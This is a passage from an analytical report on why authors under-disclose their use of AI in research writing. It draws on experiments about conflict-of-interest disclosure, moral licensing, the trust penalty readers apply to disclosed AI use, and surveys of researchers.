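Cain and colleagues explained the advisers' behaviour in two ways. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers add bias because they expect clients to discount their advice. The second is moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing something that feels honest or good. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel that the client has had fair warning and that biased advice is now acceptable.

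The difference between these explanations matters for AI because strategic exaggeration makes sense only for someone who gains by misleading the reader, whereas moral licensing could affect anyone who feels that a warning has shifted some of the responsibility to the reader.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) admit in *The Limits of Transparency* that strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to offset an expected discount, is slightly odd. A purely selfish adviser would exaggerate as much as possible even without disclosure. In the coin-jar experiment, though, advisers earned nothing extra once a guess was more than about $5 too high. An adviser who wants a guess $5 too high and expects the estimator to knock $2 off any suggestion has to suggest a value $7 too high. If a warning makes the estimator knock off $4, the suggestion has to be $9 too high.

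Estimators contribute to the problem by discounting too little. One reason is anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. In an experiment that Cain describes in his dissertation, he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or saw a vague warning like those in financial documents. The figure strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

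People who receive advice have no good way to work out how much a conflict of interest has distorted it. Some may even trust an adviser more after a disclosure, because disclosing seems honest or because the conflict looks like a sign of expertise, for example when a doctor has links to a drug company.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the explanations for the advisers' behaviour separately. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected recipients to dismiss anything too obviously inflated. In the study of moral licensing, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing. It shows that people hold this attitude,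 but the participants were judging conduct rather than giving advice, so it can't show how much of the exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment came from licensing.

The 2011 paper also includes a partial remedy. Recipients gave less weight to a conflicted adviser's suggestion when they could compare it with an unconflicted adviser's. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only when recipients saw both suggestions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted adviser's suggestion was clearly biased.

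### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired advisers with choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice, which offered different prizes. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred the prizes for die A. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they could roll a die themselves only if the chooser picked die B. About half of these advisers had to write on the advice form that they would gain if the chooser picked B, and the others had to keep quiet about it.

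Most conflicted advisers recommended die B, 77% without disclosure and 88% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Disclosure changed the choosers' behaviour much more. Without it, 42% picked die B, and with it 76% did, although choosers overall still rated die A's prizes as more attractive. Choosers who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser, who stood watching them choose.

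Sah and colleagues call this pressure the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour. Choosers may also fear that refusing will look like an accusation. In later experiments, the pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser did not know the chooser had seen it, and when choosers could decide in private or change their minds later.

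### When advisers can avoid the conflict

In all of these experiments, the researchers imposed the conflict, but real advisers can often refuse one, as when a doctor declines a drug company's gifts. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) first repeated the usual design with a new task. Advisers learned how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while their partners saw only a small corner of it and had to guess the total. Advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Disclosure again made advice more biased. The average suggestion was 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 dots too high when advisers knew their partners would be told about it.

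Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between pay that created a conflict of interest and pay for accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. As a result, advice was less biased with disclosure, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason.

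Moral licensing did not appear either. Among advisers who chose the conflict, those who had to disclose it gave no more biased advice than those who did not. Sah and Loewenstein suggest people can excuse themselves more easily for a conflict they could not avoid. But the comparison is weak, because only 17 advisers chose the conflict knowing they would have to disclose it.

In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 23% with voluntary disclosure and 16% with mandatory disclosure. Advisers in the voluntary group knew that their partners would learn if they chose not to disclose, so silence was informative. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* achieves something similar by requiring an explicit statement about AI in every paper.

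Most professional advisers also have a reputation to protect, which the coin-jar experiment left out. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had 72 people play a game in which investors chose an expert partly by the star ratings earlier investors had given. The expert estimated the value of two jars of coins, and the investor picked a jar and then rated the expert. Experts earned 75 cents for each investor who chose them and another 50 cents if the investor picked jar A.

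Experts did not favour jar A without disclosure, but with it they valued the same jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. The difference is only about 3% of a typical jar's value, and its p-value is 0.099 after accounting for each expert's many estimates. Given the same estimates, investors were also about ten percentage points more likely to pick jar A with disclosure. Deck and Tracy think that some may have wanted to help the expert, as in the dice experiment. Concern for their reputation seems to have kept the experts honest until disclosure gave them an excuse to favour jar A, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm this.

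| Experiment | Could advisers avoid the conflict? | Bias in advice, hidden conflict → disclosed conflict | Effect of disclosure on recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars (Cain and colleagues) | No | $3.32 → $7.10 above private estimate | Earned less (p = 0.052) |
| Houses (Cain and colleagues) | No | $31,351 → $51,562 above private estimate | Earned less (p < 0.05) |
| Dots (Sah and Loewenstein) | No | 29 → 92 dots too high | Earned less (p = 0.08) |
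| Dots, with a choice of pay (Sah and Loewenstein) | Yes | 62 → 8 dots too high | Earned more (p = 0.02) |
| Jars with star ratings (Deck and Tracy) | No | none → 52 cents in favour of jar A | More likely to pick the expert's jar |

### How well moral licensing replicates

Moral licensing comes from a larger body of research, much of which has held up badly. In an early experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled the studies available at the time and estimated a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign that journals had favoured positive results. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this using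 two methods, one of which reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to about zero.

*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failed attempts to reproduce a finding that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. The largest attempt had 940 participants.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues carried out a broader test in *Moral Licensing*. They drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online, usually with two and a half times the original number of participants. Moral licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the 25 repeated ones. Another 20% of the repeated findings showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 72% showed no significant effect. Don Moore co-authored both this audit and the coin-jar experiment.

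The audit included only studies that could run online, which may have affected the result. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, found licensing when other people could observe the participants (an effect of about half a standard deviation) but none when they could not. This pattern would explain many of the failed replications. A disclosure always has an audience, so licensing might still occur when people disclose a conflict of interest.

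The audit also tested a slightly different idea. In most licensing studies, a good deed makes people feel entitled to a lapse in some other area. Advisers who disclose a conflict may instead think that the other person now knows to be careful, and they could think this even if good deeds in general gave them no sense of credit.

The evidence that disclosure can make advice more biased is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosure increased the bias in their advice in three experiments, and probably in Deck and Tracy's. Loewenstein worked on the first three, so the only independent confirmation is the weakest of the four results. The participants were playing for a few dollars against strangers. Strategic exaggeration probably explains part of the behaviour and moral licensing may explain some of the rest, but nobody has measured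 how much each contributes.

### From paid advisers to AI users

Unlike the coin-jar advisers, an author who uses a chatbot isn't paid for misleading readers, so she has no reason to push them towards a particular wrong answer. But she does want them to think well of her work. If she expects a disclosure to count against her, she may play down what the AI did, which is the closest equivalent to the advisers' strategic exaggeration. This may be one reason so many statements mention only polishing.

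Sah and Loewenstein's more hopeful result could apply to AI. Authors can choose not to use it, so a disclosure rule might discourage uses they would be embarrassed to admit. But in the experiments the researchers made sure that every disclosure was true, so advisers could avoid admitting a conflict only by refusing it or, in the voluntary group, by visibly staying silent. An author who uses AI can leave it out of the disclosure statement or describe it as grammar checking, which JAMA exempts. When He and Bu compared journals with and without AI policies, they also found no sign that the rules discouraged authors from using AI.

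Moral licensing is the more worrying possibility because it doesn't depend on money. An author who plans to disclose that AI helped with her literature review may feel that readers will know to be careful, and so check fewer of the references herself. Authors usually write the statement last, so this could happen only if they know about the disclosure rule while they work. A statement that accepts responsibility could instead make authors more careful by reminding them that they will have to answer for mistakes.

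No published experiment seems to have tested whether people check AI output less carefully when they know they will have to disclose that they used AI. The closest evidence is about the effort people put into making images with AI. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues asked design students to make two images with an AI tool, first for viewers who would not know about the AI and then for viewers who would. For the second image, fewer students started from a clear idea of their own and more let the tool lead. But every student made the images in that order, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change.

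A second experiment avoided this problem by randomly dividing designers into four groups. Jussupow and colleagues told them whether the people judging their image would know about the AI, and whether those judges were experienced with such tools. When designers expected inexperienced judges to know about the AI, their prompts were 31.9% shorter and they reported 13.9% less effort, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026). With experienced judges, the effects were small and not significant. Each group had only around 30 people.

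The researchers attribute the drop in effort to designers' fear that judges would not recognise their contribution, rather than to moral licensing. If they are right, authors might make less effort when a disclosure doesn't let them explain their own contribution, and a detailed statement might do less harm than a bare label. But a shorter prompt gives a designer less control over a picture, whereas an author who skips a check may publish a false claim, so authors might put less effort into their prompts without checking their work less.

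Concern about appearances can also lead people to use AI less. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who expected a call after the task followed AI recommendations less often than others. This resembles advisers turning down conflicts of interest, except that here the people who avoided embarrassment performed worse.

Two studies suggest that people don't put more work into editing a text just because they know AI wrote it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who were told that AI had written an abstract did not edit it more than people who were told nothing about its source. Those who were willing to use AI edited it less. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), editors with at least a master's degree restructured an abstract less and swapped more individual words when they knew AI had written it.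 Participants were editing someone else's text, and neither study measured whether they caught factual errors. Still, authors who disclose AI help with drafting are in a similar position, since they also know where the text came from.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups a chatbot's draft containing some invented references, tell one group in advance that they must disclose the AI's help, and count how many invented references each group removes. They could also ask a third group to certify that they had checked every reference, as the Miami-Dade court requires of lawyers, to see whether certifying leads to more checking than disclosure alone.

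## How readers react to a statement that AI was used

In most experiments, people think less of a person or a text once they learn that AI was involved, so authors who fear readers' reactions have good reason to play down the AI's part in their work. The disclosure penalty is the trust, credit or rating that someone loses by disclosing AI use. Some readers don't impose it, and many make the opposite mistake of trusting authors who said nothing about AI.

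### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than someone who did not. The disclosers included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, and their tasks ranged from writing messages to data analysis and art. The people judging them included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, according to the researchers' own summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025).

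Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reported for the university's news service that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. According to Glessmer (2025), an academic who summarized the paper on her blog, students in the grading experiment trusted the teacher who used AI less than one who had a teaching assistant do the grading, and less than one who said nothing. Delegation alone therefore does not explain the students' lower trust.

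Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for their role. People still expect a professor or an analyst to do the thinking, and a disclosure draws attention to the part that person did not do. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation and supported it. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), splits legitimacy into three perceptions: whether people normally do the job this way, whether the person is putting in the effort, and whether the work reflects the person's own judgement. In an experiment with a short invented scenario, disclosure lowered all three perceptions as well as trust. If the explanation is right, the penalty should be smaller where people regard AI as a normal part of the job.

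Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a journal does not protect authors from this loss of trust by requiring everyone to disclose. Trust fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but it still fell. According to Ober, familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no difference. Participants trusted a person who disclosed AI use even less than an AI system doing the same task alone, so distrust of machines does not fully explain the loss of trust.

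Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, for example after running a detector. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar pattern in a 1,500-person experiment on public health messages. Participants who learned beforehand that AI had generated a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but their opinion of the institution behind it held up. Among those who learned afterwards, trust in the source dropped substantially. Participants who heard nothing about AI did not suspect it. In both sets of experiments, people whose AI use went undiscovered therefore did best, which gives authors a reason to stay quiet if they expect nobody to check.

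### When disclosure settles a suspicion

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found that disclosure can also raise trust. They showed 69 people with a background in machine learning abstracts of papers written before ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the authors' original, that original edited by the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the rest of the paper. The researchers told about half of the readers which version they were reading and asked the others to guess. Everyone then rated the abstract on statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy", from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

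| Version of the abstract | Trust, readers guessing | Trust, readers told | Clarity, readers guessing | Clarity, readers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Readers who knew the source rated the AI-edited abstracts clearest, though the differences between versions were not statistically significant. When they saw all three versions side by side, 55% preferred the edited one. Readers who did not know the source had no clear favourite, so knowing the source influenced the preference at least as much as the prose did.

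Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency raised trust for all three versions, including the fully generated one. The figures support this for the two versions with a human author, but trust in the generated abstracts hardly changed, going from 0.51 to 0.54. The researchers compared each average with the neutral point of the scale, and 0.54 differed significantly from it while 0.51 did not.

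Readers who had to guess the source attributed 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts to an AI writer or editor. Overall, they guessed the right version 35 times out of 98, about what chance would give. Their comments focused on odd phrasing and other clues to authorship. Readers who were told the source did not need to look for such clues, and were more likely to complain that an abstract gave no numbers.

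Differences in study design help to explain why disclosure increased trust among these readers but reduced it among Schilke and Reimann's participants. Akpinar and colleagues compared disclosure with explicitly inviting readers to suspect AI use, while Schilke and Reimann mostly compared it with saying nothing. The machine-learning readers also judged a text and the research behind it without knowing who wrote it, whereas Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in the person who had used AI. Akpinar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI label left trust in the text's quality unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Finally, the labels in the abstract study were precise and came from the researchers, so readers had no reason to doubt them.

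The readers probably mattered most. All 69 had used language models, and about two in five belonged to a group that strongly favoured both disclosure and the use of AI in research. For them an AI-edited abstract was ordinary practice, so the legitimacy explanation predicts little or no penalty. Suspicion alone can't explain the contrast, because Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when people already knew about the AI. But 69 readers of machine-learning abstracts are a small, specialised sample, and nobody has repeated the experiment with, say, medical journal reviewers.

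### Marking down sound work

Readers are miscalibrated when they adjust their judgment of a work too little, too much or in the wrong direction in response to what its author discloses or leaves out. For example, they may mark down good work because its author mentioned AI.

Experimenters can isolate this mistake by changing only the label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research from before the current chatbots existed, in which readers rated news articles more favourably if they believed a human had written them, even when the computer-written articles had scored higher on credibility in a blind comparison. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which students preferred correct AI answers to experts' answers until they saw which was which. In Long's experiment, some people learned less from a health message purely because they knew its source.

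The effect on what people believe is less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a British sample in which an AI label made a policy text seem less accurate and less interesting but did not significantly change support for the policy. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a similar experiment with over 1,500 Americans. The messages shifted participants' views by almost ten points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. The source may have mattered so little because readers can weigh a policy argument for themselves, whereas with a professor's grading or a scientist's data they depend on work they never see.

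Readers who believe AI was used can think less of an outlet even without any disclosure. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, some with a credit or label and some without. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated its quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct these beliefs. People who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to call its picture fake, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference.

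Outside the laboratory, readers sometimes have good reason to trust a paper less because its author used AI. JAMA's editors linked AI to a rise in invented references, and a reader who can't look up every citation may reasonably be more cautious with a paper whose author used a chatbot for the literature search. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, discusses a 2023 experiment in which 402 American lay people expected less accurate work from a researcher who delegated part of a project to a language model than from one who delegated it to a PhD student. The experimenters didn't tell them how the researcher checked the output, so they had only the fact of AI use to go on.

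Akpinar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which disclosing AI use lowered the average rating of a piece of writing and made the ratings vary more, because some readers judged AI-assisted text harshly and others didn't mind it. Two authors who make the same honest statement to a journal may therefore get quite different reviews, depending on their reviewers.

### Reading silence as human work

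Readers can also take the absence of a disclosure as evidence that the author used no AI. Psychologists first studied this kind of inference with warnings on fake news. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a notice, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought that a headline without a notice had passed a check.

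In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the researchers put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked participants which stories they would share. Sharing of stamped headlines fell from 29.8% to 16.1%, while sharing of unstamped false headlines rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. The researchers had told participants beforehand that a headline without a stamp might never have been checked.

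They also showed that a perfectly rational reader would shift in the same direction. If some false headlines carry warnings, a headline without one is a little more likely to be true than the average headline. How far a reader should shift depends on how many of the false headlines have been caught. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose half of all authors use AI and 10% of those disclose it. Of 100 papers, 50 involved AI and 5 disclose it. Of the 95 without a statement, 45 involved AI. A reader who finds no statement should therefore lower the chance that a paper involved AI from 50% to 45 in 95, or about 47%.

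In general, if u is the share of authors who use AI and d is the share of those users who disclose it, the chance that a silent paper used AI is

P(AI | silence) = u × (1 − d) / (1 − u × d)

| Share of authors using AI | 10% of users disclose | 50% of users disclose | 90% of users disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

A missing statement is informative only when most authors who use AI disclose it, and it becomes less informative as AI use becomes more common. The earlier estimate for *JAMA Network Open* was that 5.5% of articles used AI for writing and under 4% of those said so, so a missing statement lowers the probability that an article used AI for writing only from 5.5% to 5.3%. Readers who mark down the few authors who disclosed and take the rest at face value are mostly rewarding people for saying nothing.

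No experiment has shown how strongly readers of scientific papers overreact when a paper doesn't mention AI use, but several have tested labels on AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 participants in total. People who saw labels on only some of the AI images judged the unlabelled content to be more authentic. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. People recognized a false claim 84.9% of the time when its AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants who saw labels in their feed were more likely than the others to believe false claims next to human-made images, and less likely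 to believe true claims next to labelled AI images.

In this experiment, participants took a missing label as a sign that a human had made the image, which was correct in the group where every AI image had a label. They then took a human-made image as a sign that the claim was true, which nothing in the experiment supported. An editor who checks a paper less carefully because it has no AI statement may similarly be assuming that a human wrote it and that the research is therefore sound, although people can invent data without AI.

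It is unclear whether the effect carries over from images to text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on AI labels for news headlines that found no such spillover. Suspicion can also weaken the effect. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although the question may have suggested this to them.

When readers have no labels, they judge whether AI was used by whether they like the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the art they like to human artists, whatever its real source. The readers of the machine-learning abstracts seem to have reasoned similarly, and one praised a generated abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher. A well-written paper without a statement is therefore especially likely to pass for unaided work.

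Pennycook and colleagues found that also stamping "TRUE" on most of the true headlines removed the extra credit for unstamped headlines, and even reversed it slightly. Readers could see that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. Requiring an AI statement in every paper, as the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* does, works in a similar way. But the fact-checkers had looked into the headlines they stamped, while a "no AI" statement comes from the author, who has the most to gain from it.

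### Telling editing from drafting

Most people care how much the AI did. In a 2025 survey of 5,229 academics that Mirończuk cites, more than 90% accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions, but opinion on generating text was much more divided. News readers make a similar distinction when the label indicates how much AI was used. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

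But readers tend to assume the worst from a general label. In the headline experiment that Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, the label lowered trust because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. Readers also cannot correct this assumption by reading the text. In the abstract study, they labelled only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts as AI-generated and took 20 for unaided human work. AI use is even harder to detect in real papers because, as *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) points out, authors blend AI text into their own bit by bit. Readers therefore depend on the author to tell them whether AI corrected the punctuation or wrote the argument.

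Disclosure puts honest light users of AI in a bad position. Schilke and Reimann's participants trusted people less even when those people said that AI had only proofread their work. Some doubt about such claims is sensible if, as telescoper suspects, authors tend to understate what AI did for them. Suppose ten authors write "We used AI to polish the text", but three of them had it draft whole sections. A reader who can't tell them apart will treat all ten as somewhat suspect, which is unfair to the seven who told the truth and too lenient on the others.

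Readers may not reward a more detailed disclosure. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one that also covered human oversight and accountability. About two thirds said they preferred the detailed version. But according to the summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media, detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more, trust the articles less and subscribe less often. Prajod and Cools conclude that not every disclosure reduces trust, so a short notice may be safer for the writer.

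The reason an author gives for using AI may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect people's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money, though even then readers trusted the images less than they would have trusted a real photograph. Few disclosure rules ask authors why they used AI, although readers may accept some reasons, such as needing help to write in a second language.

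## Why people who use AI do not say so

An author who admits using AI loses some readers' trust. If she says nothing, she keeps that trust unless someone finds out, in which case she loses more than she would have by admitting it and may also face a sanction.

Let D be the disclosure penalty, q the chance that someone discovers undisclosed AI use, E the trust she loses if they do, and S the formal sanction, such as rejection or retraction. If she discloses, she loses D for certain. If she stays silent, she loses E + S with probability q, which is an average loss of q(E + S). Disclosure pays when

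D < q(E + S), or equivalently q > D / (E + S)

Suppose the disclosure penalty, D, is 1, and other losses are measured as multiples of it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, so the exposure penalty, E, should be larger, say 1.5. With no formal sanction, disclosing is the better choice only if the chance of being found out is above 1 / 1.5, or 67%. If exposure also brings a sanction ten times as large as the disclosure penalty, that threshold falls to 1 / 11.5, or about 9%.

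Most authors may face even less than a 9% chance of being found out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a journal checks one paper in five, catches 40% of the undisclosed AI use in those papers, and finds enough evidence to act on a quarter of the cases it catches. The chance of being found out is then 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 2%, and the sanction would have to be almost 50 times as bad as the disclosure penalty. Journals can't easily make up for weak checks with harsher punishment, because editors want stronger evidence before they impose it. COPE, for example, tells editors to retract only on clear evidence.

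Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI and owns a company that sells services to authors, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that some authors know publishers don't check carefully for AI use and take the risk of not disclosing it. He also reported a surge in requests to his company to remove the signs of AI from texts, which makes undisclosed use harder to detect.

The penalty for disclosing also differs between authors. A paper usually passes through several editors and reviewers, and Staiman points out that a single one who dislikes AI can get it rejected. He thinks authors with the least influence have the strongest reason to stay silent. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that an author who discloses AI translation may reveal that she isn't a native English speaker, which could expose her to reviewers' prejudice. They suggest hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers. They also think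 disclosing can benefit an author, because her statement gives her some evidence if a detector later flags her paper for more AI use than she disclosed.

### People who disclose anyway

Many people disclose AI use even when they are unlikely to be caught, because they would feel dishonest if they didn't. Let H be the value a person places on being honest about it. Disclosure then pays when

D < q(E + S) + H

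If D is 1, E is 1.5 and there is no sanction, someone with an H of 0 discloses only if the chance of being found out is above 67%. An H of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 33%. Someone with an H above 1 discloses even if nobody could ever find out.

*Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 researchers for the publisher Springer Nature. On average, 39% said they always disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing, and a third said they never had. In medicine, 70% said they always did and only 9% said they never did. Yet authors declared no AI use in more than nine in ten submissions to the JAMA and BMJ journals. Medical authors may rarely have used AI on those manuscripts, or may not have counted light editing, but some survey respondents probably also overstated how often they disclosed AI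 use.

Honest people disclose AI use only if they think it needs disclosing. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee gave 727 Americans a short scenario in which AI had helped with a piece of writing and no rule forbade using it. Participants imagined being either the reader or the writer and said whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use. The odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower for participants in the writer's role than for those in the reader's.

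That figure applies to scenarios in which the writer gave the AI little direction. The coefficients in the researchers' model imply that the gap between readers and writers almost disappears when the writer steers the AI towards a clear goal. The gap was widest when the AI took the lead, because readers were then more likely to want disclosure while writers were, if anything, less likely to think it necessary. The researchers suggest that people credit themselves with good results and so underestimate what the AI contributed.

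Both groups thought disclosure was less necessary if the writer could have produced similar work without AI. Staiman met an early-career researcher who doesn't report AI help with tasks he could have done himself. He may feel he is being honest, but most journals' rules make no such exception.

People also seem to feel less obliged to credit a chatbot than a person. Fang, Wen and Lee cite a 2024 study in which writers were less likely to acknowledge an AI's contribution than a human collaborator's. A person who is left out can also complain, so the omission is more likely to be discovered.

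### The reasons researchers give

In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) used earlier research to list likely influences on that decision. Several correspond to terms in the inequality: how easily readers can detect AI, the penalty for a false claim, the stigma of disclosing, and how much the writer values openness. The list also includes how often other people disclose, since few writers want to be the exception. Fang and Lee did not survey writers for this list, and they left it to later work to measure how the influences combine.

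*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, published by Oxford University Press in September 2026, reports a worldwide survey of more than 2,600 researchers. Support for disclosure was strong, but 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, and 44% worried that disclosing it would harm how others saw their work. Only 36% kept a record of their AI use during research, so many of the others would have to write a detailed statement from memory. One respondent made sure that any AI use was "undetectable as I'm not sure what to disclose".

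According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), nearly half of the journal authors surveyed did not acknowledge the extent of their AI use. Some were not asked to disclose it. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) surveyed 1,119 people who had published a journal article in the previous year. Of these, 42% said the journal had asked them to attest to whether they used AI, 40% said it had not, and 18% were unsure. Among recent book authors, 52% said nobody had asked, as did 61% of grant applicants.

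At the same time, the publisher updated its guidelines for authors and editors. It now expects authors of books and journal articles to disclose any significant use of AI, to check what the AI produced, and to take care when giving AI tools unpublished or copyrighted work. Authors are left to decide which uses are significant.

In *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, 75 of 110 researchers who used AI said they had not disclosed it. They could give several reasons.

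| Reason for not disclosing | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|
| The use was too minor | 60% |
| Disclosure did not seem necessary | 56% |
| Unsure how or where to disclose | 19% |
| The journal, conference or funder did not require it | 17% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 16% |
| Did not think of it until after publication | 3% |

Six of the 110 volunteered that they had not yet published any work involving AI, so they had had nothing to disclose.

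Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a larger survey with similar findings, in which Yusuf and colleagues (2025) studied 777 researchers. Likely reasons for not disclosing AI use included researchers deciding for themselves that the use was appropriate and seeing AI use as normal. People who come to see a chatbot as they see a spellchecker stop thinking of it as something to report. Staiman adds that some authors may not notice they are using AI, because software companies have built it into search, email and word processors.

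Other evidence points more strongly to fear. Staiman calls it the main reason, based on conversations with the researchers he trains. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* cites a Harvard Business Review analysis which concluded that office workers hide AI use mostly because they fear for their careers, and rarely because they don't know what their employer expects. The researchers He and Bu also suspect that fear of stigma helps explain why so few papers disclose AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), but they did not ask any authors.

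Confusion about the rules probably explains only part of why authors don't disclose AI use. The JAMA Network's submission form leaves authors little doubt about where to report AI use or whether editing counts, yet few declare any. This is partial evidence that clearer rules would not close most of the disclosure gap. It is also more comfortable to say that the use was too minor than to admit being afraid, so the 16% in the table may be too low.

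Some researchers are willing to use AI without disclosing it. *Nature* surveyed 5,000 researchers in 2025, and *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports the answers of those in mid-career. Asked whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, 17% said they had, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to.

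Supporting disclosure in principle does little to make people disclose their own AI use. In *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (2025), 63 digital humanists thought disclosing AI use was necessary, but only 28 of them had ever done so. Some of the other 35 may never have used AI in a publication. Most participants saw disclosure as more the responsibility of institutions than of individuals.

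### Shame in anonymous surveys

People may hide their AI use even when an honest answer could not harm them, because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas looked for this bias with an anonymous survey that asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and their peers'. People often find it easier to say that a friend has an embarrassing habit than to admit to it themselves.

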